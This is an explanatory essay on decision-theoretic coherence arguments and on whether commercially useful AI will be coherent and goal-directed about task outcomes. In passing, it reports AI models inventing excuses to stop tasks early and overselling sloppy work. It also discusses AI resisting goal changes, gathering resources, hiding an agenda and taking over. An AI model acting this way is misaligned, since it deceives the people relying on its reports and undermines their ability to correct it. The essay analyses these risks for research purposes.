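# The argument that useful AI must be coherent about task outcomes

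## What coherence arguments prove and what they leave open

Coherence arguments, which come from decision theory, conclude that an agent whose preferences conflict with one another will, in some situations, choose in ways that leave it worse off by its own standards. Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have used these arguments to predict that very capable machines will act as if they were maximising a single, consistent measure of value, a prediction the philosopher Adam Bales sets out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*.

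Coherence arguments give an agent reason not to defeat its own ends, but they do not determine what those ends are. If an AI's end were the exact sequence of movements it happens to make, nothing it did could count as self-defeating. Coherence arguments alone therefore do not show that an AI will be coherent about task outcomes. The argument from usefulness is meant to supply that step. People want AI that finishes projects, earns profits and makes discoveries, and a system that keeps undoing its own work will not do any of that.

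### Money pumps and expected utility

Nobody can refute a preference for onion over pineapple on a pizza, but several such preferences can be inconsistent with one another. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and one dollar. A waiter offers to replace the mushroom with pineapple for one cent, and the diner pays. The waiter then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts both offers and now has a slice of mushroom pizza and 99 cents. A diner who would pay a cent for every swap loses three cents per cycle and has one cent left after 33 cycles.

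This is a money pump. The diner is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Here the alternative was to keep the slice and the dollar, which is better assuming the diner likes having money. Coherence means avoiding choices that leave you worse off, by your own preferences, than another available choice would. The diner could become coherent by reversing any one of the three preferences, and the argument gives no reason to choose one reversal over the others.

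When outcomes are uncertain, choosing consistently means maximising expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to someone, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and toss a fair coin, then give one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple.

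Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox to explain why outcomes should be weighed in exactly this way. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If *u* is the utility of $1 million, *v* is the utility of $5 million, and winning nothing has utility 0, then taking the sure million requires *u* > 0.9*v*. Taking the 45% chance requires 0.45*v* > 0.5*u*, which is the same as 0.9*v* > *u*, so no values of *u* and *v* fit both preferences.

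A seller can profit from this by letting a coin toss decide whether the person gets to play, with the sure $1 million as the default prize. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million and will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, that gamble has a 90% chance of winning, but the person now prefers the sure million and pays another penny to switch back.

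John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in this area. An agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities) satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
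- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when Z fills up the remaining probability in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z beats Y, and some other mixture of them loses to Y.

The theorem shows that if an agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine every choice it makes among ten outcomes, including the 45 pairs and the infinitely many lotteries over them. The axioms allow those numbers to take any values.

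Completeness looks like the most harmless of the four axioms, but Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the whole case depends on it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes preferences that are already complete and transitive. An agent's preferences can have gaps. Given a choice between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, an agent may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg, whereas an indifferent agent would then take the egg and the dollar. An agent with such a gap could trade the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive,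 it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever going against its preferences. Even so, no utility function represents the agent. One commenter on Thornley's post replied that defeating the coherence arguments would take a stronger case against completeness, and against other possible routes to it. If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being a maximiser of expected utility. The argument from usefulness needs little more than the claim that pursuing dominated strategies is a bad idea, which still holds.

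### How a twitching robot comes out coherent

If we accept the theorems and suppose that a capable AI will maximise expected utility, what this tells us about its behaviour depends on the outcome space, the set of results that the agent's preferences rank and over which we count its losses. The outcomes could be world states, meaning how things stand at a given time, regardless of how they came about. They could also be histories, meaning whole sequences of the agent's observations and actions.

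Whether the diner is worse off depends on whether the diner's preferences are over world states or histories. A mushroom slice with 99 cents is a worse world state than a mushroom slice with a dollar, but the diner may like the history with three swaps best. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the everyday example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris, then pays again to fly home. The traveller is back at the starting point with less money, but the airline has not run a money pump, because the traveller wanted the trip.

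Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), turned this freedom into a general objection. Shah, an AI safety researcher, was attacking one particular claim: that merely knowing an agent to be intelligent lets us infer that it has goals. (Shah treats separately the claim that people will build goal-directed AI anyway, for economic reasons among others.)

The objection starts from a policy, a rule π that fixes what the agent does after every possible history so far. Call a complete history *h* faithful if every action in it is the one that π prescribes. Now define a utility function:

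*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is faithful to π, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces a faithful history with certainty, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can score higher than 1, and a policy with any chance of departing from π scores lower. So π maximises expected utility, and no strategy dominates it. Nothing in the reasoning depended on which policy π was, so every policy passes the test. (Shah's own version awards one point per step. Scoring the whole history avoids a wrinkle, since with points per step an agent could sometimes gain by disobeying π once in order to last longer and collect more points.)

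Shah's best-known example is a robot that twitches. Its motors are connected to a random-number generator, whose numbers count among the robot's observations, and π maps each number to a twitch. The robot scores a perfect 1. But if being goal-directed means reliably bringing about a certain result across varied circumstances and obstacles, it would be strange to call the robot goal-directed, because it brings about no particular result.

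*U* gives a twitching robot no reason to guard its power supply, because it does not reward twitching as such. If the battery dies, the faithful history is the one in which the robot lies still, and that history also scores 1. Assuming that the AI is intelligent does not change this. Shah imagines an agent that contains an excellent model of how its actions would change the future but never consults it when choosing what to do.

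This matters for AI risk because the usual worries about powerful maximisers, such as that they will gather resources or resist changes to their goals, depend on the machine having goals. The robot satisfies the theorems but gives no cause for these worries.

Restricting preferences to world states blocks the construction. If utility depends only on the final state, two routes to the same state must have the same utility. Suppose a robot ranks a full battery above an empty one. If it drains its battery and finishes where it started, it has reached a worse state than it could have, and a preference for the route it took can't justify that. The restriction fails if the world state contains a complete record of past actions, because preferences over states can then encode preferences over histories, so the states have to be fairly coarse. It also doesn't rule out an agent that is indifferent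 among all states, which can twitch forever without reaching a state it ranks lower.

The coherence theorems do not require outcomes to be states, and Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applies equally well to a set of histories. Yudkowsky chose examples in which the outcomes are states, such as pizza, money and the lives that a hospital budget can save. He says explicitly in the essay that coherence does not settle which things to value.

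There are also good reasons to want a richer outcome space. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study preferences that depend on what would have happened under a different decision. For example, a doctor might count a death under treatment as worse if the patient would have lived without it. Other researchers had doubted that such preferences were coherent or even transitive. Koch and colleagues define them over all the potential outcomes together, rather than the realised outcome alone, and prove that they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on this larger space. But philosophers have long known that if one may always redescribe the options more finely, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of preferences.

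### A force on things that already have goals

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez found Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace's essay proposes what that connection might be.

Grace objects that Shah argues about what coherence logically implies, when the practical question is what it makes likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviours far more common than others.

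Shah could reply that if every agent already counts as coherent, coherence cannot put pressure on any of them to change. Grace answers by looking at what is inside the agent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what the agent did, but that function may have nothing to do with whatever produced the behaviour. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably move once its couple has settled the argument.

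In another of Grace's examples, the conflict costs money. An assistant program signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. Some exotic utility function ranks that sequence of purchases highest. But suppose the program really contains one preference for gym access, another for better memberships and a third for saving money, and weighs them differently from one step to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. It might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent competitors might displace it.

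Grace guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will resemble its old self with fewer internal conflicts. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one precise sequence of red and blue purchases. It will also waste less effort, so it will have a stronger effect on the world in the direction it already favored. That makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

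The essay does not estimate how strong the force is. It cannot be overwhelming, because people still choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. In a follow-up page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists four conditions that must hold before an agent would reform without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the conflict, which may be hidden in a logical relation among all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must be able to change its own preferences. Finally, it must treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, when it could just as well conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade along the way was an improvement.

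Shah replied in the comments under Grace's essay that Grace had misunderstood the objection. Shah objected to people inferring from an agent's rationality that it cares about things at all. If one instead assumes from the start that the agent cares about things, and that those things are fairly simple, Shah wrote, the coherence argument "goes through fine". It was not obvious to Shah that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, or that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

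Grace then offered a distinction that resolved most of the dispute. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them. Shah agreed that this was basically right, but said the earlier step, from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals", was relatively weak. They also agreed that little is known about this force toward stronger goals. It probably does not exist in an agent without goals. It may become substantial as soon as an agent has even a slight goal, or it may stay small until the agent is already close to single-minded.

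So the twitching robot is safe from Grace's force, and a system with a slight, erratic tendency to finish what it starts is not.

### Health points and artificial livers

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was "broadly correct". Ngo later added a note expressing doubt about the two definitions in that post, but stood by its general thrust. Ngo thought Grace's later essay made the case for a force without fixing the underlying concept. In Ngo's view, nobody has explained what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a formal model, to maximise expected utility.

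Shah showed that every agent counts as maximising utility if utility is defined through behaviour. Anyone who defines it through inner preferences instead has to explain what those preferences are. A footnote in Grace's essay roughly defines a preference as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this still defines preferences by behaviour.

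Ngo draws an analogy to the health points in many video games, where a character dies when its points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always good. The concept has something to do with real health, since people also die if they take too much damage. But this does not mean that a person has a number of health points, or that anyone knows what such a number would measure.

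Daniel Kokotajlo answered that this might underrate the theorems. He imagined a proof that any doctor who sorts emergency patients well must act as if each patient had health points, with similar injuries removing similar numbers of points. He thought this would be a great advance, even if "damage" remained an intuitive notion. Ngo agreed that it would be an advance for sorting patients, but not for treating them. He argued that an engineer trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways, because the concept has no definite meaning at that scale.

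The liver example is a good reason not to infer an AI's inner design from a theorem about choices. Ngo's objection has less force against a claim about observable results, because an outsider can count those without knowing the inner design, as a hospital can count surviving patients without a theory of health.

### What a system would have done

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, thought Shah had made the theorems look emptier than they are. In the discussion under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to claim that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility, because this requires a trivial notion of outcomes, such as treating each entire history as an outcome. He added that even this works less well for somebody who knows what a system would do in situations that have not come up. For example,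 a full account of what a trader would do at other prices and with other goods in hand fits far fewer rankings of the goods than a single series of trades does.

Shah conceded that the theory is no longer vacuous once we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour, but asked how that could help the argument in dispute. The argument assumes only that an AI is intelligent, and nobody can work out from that what the AI would do at other prices.

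Shah may have conceded too much, because counterfactuals alone do not defeat the construction. The function *U* comes from a complete policy, which already covers every situation that has not come up. Counterfactuals rule anything out only once someone has decided which differences between histories matter, for example by counting two histories that end with the same pizza and the same money as the same outcome.

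Wentworth replied, in effect, that it is usually easy to decide what counts as a resource, because limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently, and a biologist can check whether it does. The theorems might turn out to be wrong about the bacterium, which would be worth knowing. Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He said that for a particular system, it will often be obvious what counts as a resource, and the theorems will then have real content. He thought the flaw was in the abstract argument, which doesn't specify a system or a resource. Wentworth called that a fair answer.

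Natural selection determined what counts as a loss for the bacterium, and Yudkowsky specified what counts as a loss for the diner in his example about pizza and pennies. The mathematics does not specify which outcomes count as losses for an AI system, and until something else does, the system's coherence rules out no behaviour.

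## The argument from usefulness, premise by premise

Someone who orders a bridge has already settled what counts as a loss, such as a late bridge or no bridge at all. The argument from usefulness is that orders like this one, placed with AI systems, fill the gap that the mathematics leaves. Customers and developers decide which systems to keep, and they will tend to keep the ones that do not work against themselves on the results people want. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

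1. People build and buy AI systems to get certain results. (Economic)
2. Those results are facts about the world, such as a standing bridge or the balance of an account. (Empirical)
3. A system whose actions cancel one another out on those results does not deliver them. (Definitional)
4. Developers stop training systems that fail to deliver, and customers stop buying and using them. (Economic)
5. So the AI systems that remain in use will be coherent about those results. (Conclusion)

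The premises are about what customers want, so they don't show that the system's own preferences are coherent. A system could please every customer and still have preferences nobody would recognise, or none at all. The conclusion must therefore mean that the system's choices will cause few needless losses, measured in the outcomes the customer cares about. Because this is a claim about behaviour, Ngo's objection does little to weaken it.

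### How firm the premises are

Todd's economic argument in *Why AI wont do what we want by default* is that a chatbot isn't very useful compared with a system that can complete an open-ended goal, such as making its owner money. Todd thinks this is why AI companies are trying so hard to build agents that are good at pursuing long-term goals. The argument doesn't apply to chatbots sold for companionship, because those customers are paying for the conversation itself.

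The premise that results are facts about the world is the one that excludes the twitching robot. Shah's construction depends on treating every history as a separate outcome. But a customer who wants an invoice paid doesn't care which of several thousand possible sequences of clicks paid it. All the histories that end in a paid invoice count as one outcome, and paying it, cancelling the payment and paying again is just a slow way to get there. The outcome need not be a single moment either. Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI alignment, points out that coherence arguments also work for preferences over several future times, or over a whole period. (A hospital that wants a ventilator to run all night has a preference of this kind.)

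This premise is empirical because customers could have wanted something other than results. A ballet audience, for example, pays to see the steps. Even a customer who wants an invoice paid would object if the money came out of a stranger's account, so real orders usually combine a result with limits on how to reach it.

The premise about cancelling is true by definition only in the extreme case, where a system builds a wall every morning, knocks it down every afternoon, and so ends each day without one. Real systems waste part of their effort. If 90 of a system's 100 steps move a project forward and the other ten each undo one of them, the project ends up 80 steps ahead. Whether that counts as failure depends on the deadline and on what a rival system could have done, so it can't be decided by definition. The conclusion is therefore also a matter of degree. A system in use will be about as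 coherent as its job and its competition require.

The fourth premise concerns selection, which starts before anyone buys an AI. In a later reply to Shah's objection, Yudkowsky said it happens during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly. A strong enough preference for running in circles could make circling coherent, but this training would remove that preference.

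One participant in that discussion answered with the example of pupils playing a pretend stock market in a classroom. Suppose the pupils all want to make the share prices briefly match their favourite funny numbers, and none of them cares about finishing with pretend money. The market will be full of obvious chances for profit that nobody takes, and a theorem about consistent traders won't describe any of the pupils. Another participant replied that these pupils will soon run out of money, which leaves the trading to whoever follows a coherent procedure. That is right about any market that puts bankrupt players out of action, if at least a few players want to win. The argument therefore depends heavily on somebody enforcing the losses.

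For AI, developers do enforce some of them. Some past AIs acted a bit lazy and the labs retrained them to push harder, according to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

Enforcement is patchy, though. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, describes AIs inventing nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task was complete and overselling sloppy work. People kept using these models, and the post's author often gave them non-trivial tasks. Customers keep a flawed system if it beats the alternatives, and they can only reject failures they notice. A system that leaves a job half done and writes a persuasive report may do better in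 the market than one that admits the job is unfinished. So the fourth premise holds for failures that are visible and worse than a competitor's.

Of the routes to greater coherence that Grace described, the argument relies only on pressure from makers and competitors. It doesn't depend on the system's own reasons for becoming coherent, so the four conditions that AI Impacts lists for an agent to make itself coherent without outside help need not hold.

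### How its proponents put it

In 2019, Shah, whose objection created the gap, gave an early version of the argument for filling it. Shah reasoned that people are at least partly goal-directed and want powerful AI to help them reach their goals, so it would be natural for them to build goal-directed AI. Shah added that, strictly, this shows only that the person and the AI together should be goal-directed. Someone could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. But the further the AI's abilities exceed the person's, the more the person gains by delegating decisions, until the AI looks mostly goal-directed on its own.

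Shah had a separate economic reason. A system that searches for ways to reach a result can find some that no person would have thought of. Shah's example is move 37, which startled expert commentators when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah concluded that a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He said this was not "set in stone", as it would be if it followed from a theorem, so engineers could look for other designs that are equally efficient. A commenter objected that goal-directed agents provide efficiency "for free", while any alternative must be both efficient and safe, and may drift back toward goal-direction under competition. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is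 less efficient than it looks, and hoped to convince the relevant people of this. Both agreed that developers would select for efficiency, but they disagreed about whether developers would take the risk of catastrophe into account.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein are more confident about the economics. They say economic pressure clearly favours behavioural goal-directedness, by which they mean reliably achieving outcomes. They allow one exception, which resembles Shah's. An AI might only suggest plans for people to carry out if they wish, in which case the people and the AI together form a goal-directed system. One reader answered that reliability implies control. Modern cars are far more powerful than early ones and also safer, because buyers want power they can direct. No one would buy a car that very reliably reached its destination if the driver could not choose the destination. This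 answer accepts the premises of the argument from usefulness but narrows its conclusion.

Gillen's contribution is to explain why customers specify results in the first place. In Gillen's view, people build intelligent agents because they know which outcome they want better than they know how to reach it. He regards this as the main difference between agents and most other computer programs. The person who writes a payroll program knows every step in advance. The person who asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier doesn't, and would have less use for the agent otherwise. If this is right, usefulness requires more than not cancelling one's own work. The agent also has to deal with obstacles that nobody listed, which makes its behaviour goal-directed. (Gillen agrees that people also have strong preferences about methods, and thinks that an agent with only those would be pretty useless.)

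Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, makes the argument without relying on what customers want: "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks." Ruthenis argues that any process that carries out a complicated task must take many actions toward the same end, perhaps over a long time and in several fields, some of which it may first have to discover. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely any process that can complete it will resemble an agent with that task as its goal. As support, Ruthenis cites AI companies' eagerness to do well on a benchmark from the organisation METR that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

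A "process" here could be one model, a model inside a scaffold, or a company full of people and programs. Ruthenis was replying to the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who doubted that capable minds grow more coherent but basically accepted this point about processes. Ruthenis also argued that any highly capable mind would modify itself to become coherent, because its parts with long-term goals would come to control the rest. The argument from usefulness doesn't support that claim about minds.

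A different version appeared in 2023, in a reply to the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had suggested that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. The reply defines general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence, and proposes replacing "intelligence" with "general competence" in the older arguments about AI risk. An AI with low coherence would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle in the marketplace, and possibly in training. Developers who train AI to do things for people are therefore selecting for general competence.

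Selecting for the product of intelligence and coherence does not guarantee that both increase. Suppose one system has intelligence 10 and coherence 0.5, and a rival has intelligence 4 and coherence 0.9. Their competence scores are 5 and 3.6, so customers would choose the less coherent system. Ruthenis's version has no such trade-off, because a task whose parts must all fit together requires a minimum level of coherence that extra intelligence can't make up for. The multiplication also assumes that we can measure the two factors separately. In another reply to Sohl-Dickstein, someone asked how anyone could estimate an agent's power without already taking into account its difficulty in being coherent.

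The strongest conclusion comes from the third chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their online supplement *Learning to Want* summarises it as the claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things. By "want" they mean that an AI will reliably steer the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, not that it will have human-style feelings. A blog response to the book, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), identifies this step, whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences, as the part worth examining. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the response's title in the ordinary sense of "want" and still keep their claim about behaviour.

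The selection they describe happens mostly in training. Harder problems, such as developing medical cures, call for more initiative, so labs will train AIs to show more of it. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that a tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from a tendency to persevere, and more so as the tasks get harder. This claim goes further than the numbered argument, which requires only that a system deliver the result while somebody wants it.

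### Do the theorems add anything?

Shah granted that the coherence argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but added that assuming such an agent builds in goal-directedness from the start, so that one is only working out its implications. The same complaint applies to the argument from usefulness, which starts from systems that succeed at bringing about results and concludes that they don't defeat themselves in doing so. One critic of Yudkowsky's reply likewise argued that if "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, one can derive goal-directedness from it, but the derivation is "partly trivial and circular".

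For the simplest kind of task, the complaint is correct. Suppose the customer cares only whether the job succeeds, and the system ranks its plans by their probability of success. Probabilities are numbers, so the ranking has no gaps and no cycles, which gives completeness and transitivity. Now let M be a mixed plan that carries out plan A with probability *p* and plan C otherwise. Then:

P(success with M) = *p* × P(success with A) + (1 − *p*) × P(success with C).

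If A is likelier to succeed than B, replacing A with B lowers the total chance of success for any *p* above 0, whatever C is, so independence holds. Continuity follows from the same formula, because M's chance of success approaches A's as *p* approaches 1 and C's as *p* approaches 0. The customer's demand for success and some arithmetic are therefore enough to show that the system satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

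The reasoning behind the theorems is useful when a job has more than one measure of success, as most jobs do. Suppose an AI buys materials for two building sites. The customer wants both buildings finished soon and at low cost, and a day's delay matters equally at either site. The AI pays $500 for express delivery to save a day at the northern site, but accepts a day's delay at the southern site to save $200. The reverse would have caused the same total delay and cost $300 less.

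Let *d* be the value of a day in dollars. Paying for the express delivery makes sense only if *d* is at least 500, and accepting the delay makes sense only if *d* is at most 200, so no value of *d* fits both decisions. The customer never named a price for a day and may not have one in mind, but any fixed price would have prevented the loss. (Having a fixed price in advance is not the only protection. An agent of Thornley's kind, with gaps in its preferences, could avoid the loss by remembering the options it had turned down in the north.)

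Yudkowsky gives a smaller example of the same thing. An agent trades five apples on Monday for something that it trades on Tuesday for two oranges, then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. Training that removes such losses makes the agent's separate habits consistent with one another, even though nothing inside the agent enforces overall consistency. Yudkowsky regards the result as an imperfect shadow of utility maximisation, and thinks the agent's power comes from how well these habits fit together.

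The best reply to Shah's complaint is that the reasoning behind the theorems connects the results a customer sees to decisions that nobody inspects. A customer sees the final bill and the completion date, but may never look at the delivery decisions. The reasoning predicts that a system under strong enough pressure on cost and speed will come to give a day in the north the same weight as a day in the south. Saying only that the customer wants the work done cheaply and soon leaves out that prediction.

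The reply doesn't make the theorems a source of goals. Shah has said that they simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think, and in the example of the building sites, someone had to want the buildings first. The theorems also don't create any pressure to be coherent. A $300 mismatch will disappear if a developer notices it or a competitor undercuts the system, but a three-cent mismatch may last forever. The argument from usefulness therefore depends mostly on its economic and empirical premises. Another participant in the debate over Shah's post concluded that if you are going to argue from empirical facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much. The building sites example suggests that they help a little when a result has several parts that a system must trade off.

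### One task, many tasks, and a goal of its own

"The AI will be coherent" can mean that its actions fit together within one task, that its choices fit together across different tasks, or that it has a goal of its own that it would pursue even without being given a task. The premises support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The premises give good support to coherence within a task, up to the level that the task and the competition require, but not to coherence across separate tasks. Suppose two contractors are competing to build the same bridge, and both use the same AI model to write their bids. In each run, the model writes the best bid it can for the contractor who is paying. Every improvement to one bid lowers the other contractor's chances, so the model is working against itself if we count both runs together. Neither contractor has reason to complain, because each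 got a better bid. A model that stayed consistent across the two jobs would have to favour one contractor and would lose the other as a customer, so demand here penalises coherence across jobs.

What counts as one task depends on how much a customer hands over. If a business owner gives an AI the accounts, the hiring and the sales, any conflict among them reduces profit, so the owner has a reason to want it resolved. Todd's example of an open-ended goal, "make me money", covers nearly everything a company does. As customers order larger results, their demand for coherence will cover more of what the system does, as Ruthenis's version predicts, but it won't extend beyond what they have ordered. A system can therefore be excellent at every job people pay for without those jobs serving a common goal. The 2023 reply overlooks this when it treats coherence in the marketplace and coherence in taking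 over the world as the same quantity.

That a useful AI would have a goal of its own is a further claim. A builder hired for one bridge stops when it is finished, while a builder devoted to bridges looks for another to build and argues if the customer cancels. The two may behave identically while the contract lasts. Customers who cancel an order want the work to stop, so the same pressure that favours diligence during the job favours stopping afterwards, at least where the customer can see whether the system has stopped. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, answers Yudkowsky and Soares along these lines in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that the aim is AI that follows instructions safely, which doesn't require giving it the right long-term goals of its own.

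Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go beyond that aim. In their book, a fictional AI called Sable trains on hard problems and develops tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill and never to waste a scarce resource. When Sable later works on a set of mathematics problems, it seeks knowledge and skill, but not only to find new ways of attacking them, according to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*. Soares adds, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that the targets an AI pursues need not be the ones its developers trained it on. Both are predictions about what training produces in a system. Customers' demand for finished work may be why the training happens, but we can't conclude from it that such drives will form, because a system without them could deliver the same work.

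In the discussion where Ruthenis made the point about tasks, another researcher drew a similar distinction between two kinds of coherence. The first is the ability to keep pursuing a goal for a long time, even while others try to trick the AI into, say, emptying its own bank account. Customers will pay for this ability, and a superintelligent AI would need it to realise its full economic value. The second is the ability to cover up a hidden agenda consistently without any training in doing so, and an AI could realise its full economic value without it.

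## How a task makes self-defeating behaviour measurable

A customer who wants an invoice paid treats thousands of different histories as the same outcome. Writing a function that maps each history to its outcome shows exactly which behaviour the order rules out. An outsider can also use the function to count the unpaid invoices or leftover defects that result when a system works against itself.

### Scoring the result instead of the history

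Let *Z* be the function that takes a complete history *h* and returns the result that the user scores. For a robot unloading a van, *Z*(*h*) could be the number of boxes in the storeroom at the end of the day. Now allow only utility functions of the form

*U*(*h*) = *u*(*Z*(*h*)),

where *u* assigns a number to each possible result. Two histories that end with the same number of boxes in the storeroom then have the same utility, whatever the robot did along the way.

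Shah's utility function gave 1 to every history faithful to a policy π and 0 to all the others. If twitching moves no boxes, the twitching robot beside the van will end the day with none unloaded, whether it follows π exactly or twitches its left arm at noon when π prescribed the right. Shah's function gives the first day 1 and the second 0. Any function of the number of boxes unloaded must give both days the same score, so restricting utility to such functions excludes Shah's.

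To bring it back, *Z* would have to distinguish faithful histories from unfaithful ones. For one particular policy, adding a single entry to the result would be enough, such as whether the robot obeyed its random numbers. To do this for every possible policy, *Z* would have to record every action.

Without that protection, another policy can dominate twitching. Suppose *u* rises with the number of boxes. A robot that carries in whatever boxes it finds never scores lower than the twitching robot, and it scores higher whenever the van isn't empty. (The restricted form still allows a *u* that gives every result the same number, so only the user's wish to have the boxes inside rules twitching out.)

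A user who chose *u* beforehand can find fault with a system even when *Z* records every action, just as a ballet audience can fault a dancer for missing a step.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) proves a small theorem about the same kind of restriction. The theorem assumes that the agent always sees the full state of the world, each action fixes the next state, and only the final state has value. It shows that some policies are optimal only if all final states are valued equally. These are the policies whose choices contradict one another, directly or through a chain, across all the final states.

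A hypothetical robot can move a pallet to any of three warehouse bays each night but always leaves it where it is. If the robot is doing as well as possible, bay 1 must be at least as good as the other two, because a pallet that starts there stays there. The same reasoning applies to bays 2 and 3, so the robot is optimal only for an owner who doesn't care which bay the pallet is in. If the robot is only nearly optimal, never falling more than $5 short of the best it could have done, then no bay can be worth over $5 more than another.

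An owner who prefers bay 2 loses because the pallet is somewhere else, even though nobody in this example trades with the robot or tries to exploit it. Wentworth uses this to answer people who dismiss coherence arguments because they think nobody will ever money-pump them.

The theorem assumes that the earlier steps have no value. If those steps can earn rewards of any size, a construction like Shah's works again, so the theorem is informative mainly about agents that act now to affect results much later. A firm that pays a contractor by the hour and never inspects the work, for example, is rewarding the earlier steps instead of the result. The proof also fails when the agent can't see the full state of the world. An AI hunting for software defects doesn't know where they all are, so we have to judge its choices by what it could have known when it made them.

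### Defects per hour

Suppose an AI has a fixed number of hours to remove defects from a program, and the user scores only the total removed. The AI spends its hours on one module, where it removes 1 defect per hour, though it could remove 4 per hour in another. If it moved ten of those hours to the second module, it would remove 40 defects in that time instead of 10, leaving the program with 30 fewer defects for the same amount of work.

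If the outcomes were histories, the AI's choice could reflect a preference for the first module. When *Z* is the number of defects removed, the utility function can't include that preference, so the AI has wasted 30 removals.

This figure assumes that the second module still yields 4 defects per hour after ten hours, and that the AI knew the two rates or could easily have found them out. If it had good reason to think the first module was the faulty one, its choice was sensible but turned out badly, which isn't self-defeating. Working out the best allocation also takes time. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, so a fair comparison counts the AI's planning hours as part of the same time budget.

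In most programs the easy defects go first, and the rate in each module falls as the work continues. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the current rates in two modules, meaning the number of defects per hour that a little more time there would remove. If the AI takes a small amount of time δ from module 1 and gives it to module 2, the total changes by about

δ × (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

If *r*₂ is larger than *r*₁, this move removes more defects without using more time, so the original allocation was wasteful. An allocation can therefore be efficient only if every module that gets any time has the same rate, λ, and every module that gets none has a rate of λ or less. If each module's rate falls as it gets more time, any allocation that meets this condition removes as many defects as possible.

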